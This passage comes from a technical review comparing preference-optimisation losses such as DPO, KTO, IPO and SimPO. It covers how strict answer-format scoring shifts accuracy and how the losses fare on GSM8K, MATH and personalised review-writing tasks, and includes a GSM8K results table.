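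Whether a shift counts as harm can depend on how strictly a program checks the output. Yuan's study of financial filings measured accuracy at extracting fields partway through training, when the scaled margin was about 3. Accuracy was 61.6% by exact matching and 98.8% when equivalent forms such as "Item 1" and "1" both counted. The change of form was harmless to a reader, but software that required the original form would have failed on more than a third of the items.

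The 30-point drop on the task of choosing one of five labels was real, although the average likelihood of the preferred responses had hardly changed. Most of the drop occurred while the scaled margin grew from 1 to 3, and for a time the model often wrote something other than a valid label.

### Mathematics and larger models

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* cites four earlier papers for the claim that DPO tends to degrade mathematics and reasoning, and attributes this to the small number of correct responses. The Eurus results fit that account, since DPO lowered the models' scores on most tests while KTO and NCA raised the average. But in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, DPO improved the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 models at each of several sizes, using pairs that the models had generated from GSM8K problems.

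| GSM8K accuracy | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 85.8 |

KTO came last among the preference losses in mathematics at 7 billion parameters. This suggests that supporting the preferred response isn't the main thing that matters there, since KTO should otherwise have beaten DPO and SimPO. The ranking is tentative because training used LoRA and the IPO and KTO figures have no reported spread. Without log-probabilities, we also can't rule out that DPO caused little displacement on these pairs.

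Part of the difference between losses comes from the answer format. SimPO's 7B model scored 4.9 points higher, and SFT scored 3.9 points lower, when the scoring program required the exact format than when it accepted any recognisable answer. On the harder MATH problems, five training methods at 1.5 billion parameters scored within 0.54 points of one another.

In Pipano and colleagues' results, too, less displacement did not consistently mean a better model. SquaredPO caused much less displacement than DPO. It did slightly better on coding but worse on science and mathematics questions, where one would expect the most benefit. Elsewhere the two were largely on par.

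For ordinary writing, where DPO has a good record despite displacement, there is little sign that the choice of loss matters. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) compared DPO with IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO on two tasks in which the model writes product reviews in the style of a particular user. None of the four consistently beat DPO, and several results were noticeably worse on ROUGE-L and METEOR, which measure overlap with a reference text. A loss with an SFT term might have been expected to do well on such measures. (For CPO, the paper cites constrained policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning method with the same initials, so it is uncertain which method that entry refers to.)
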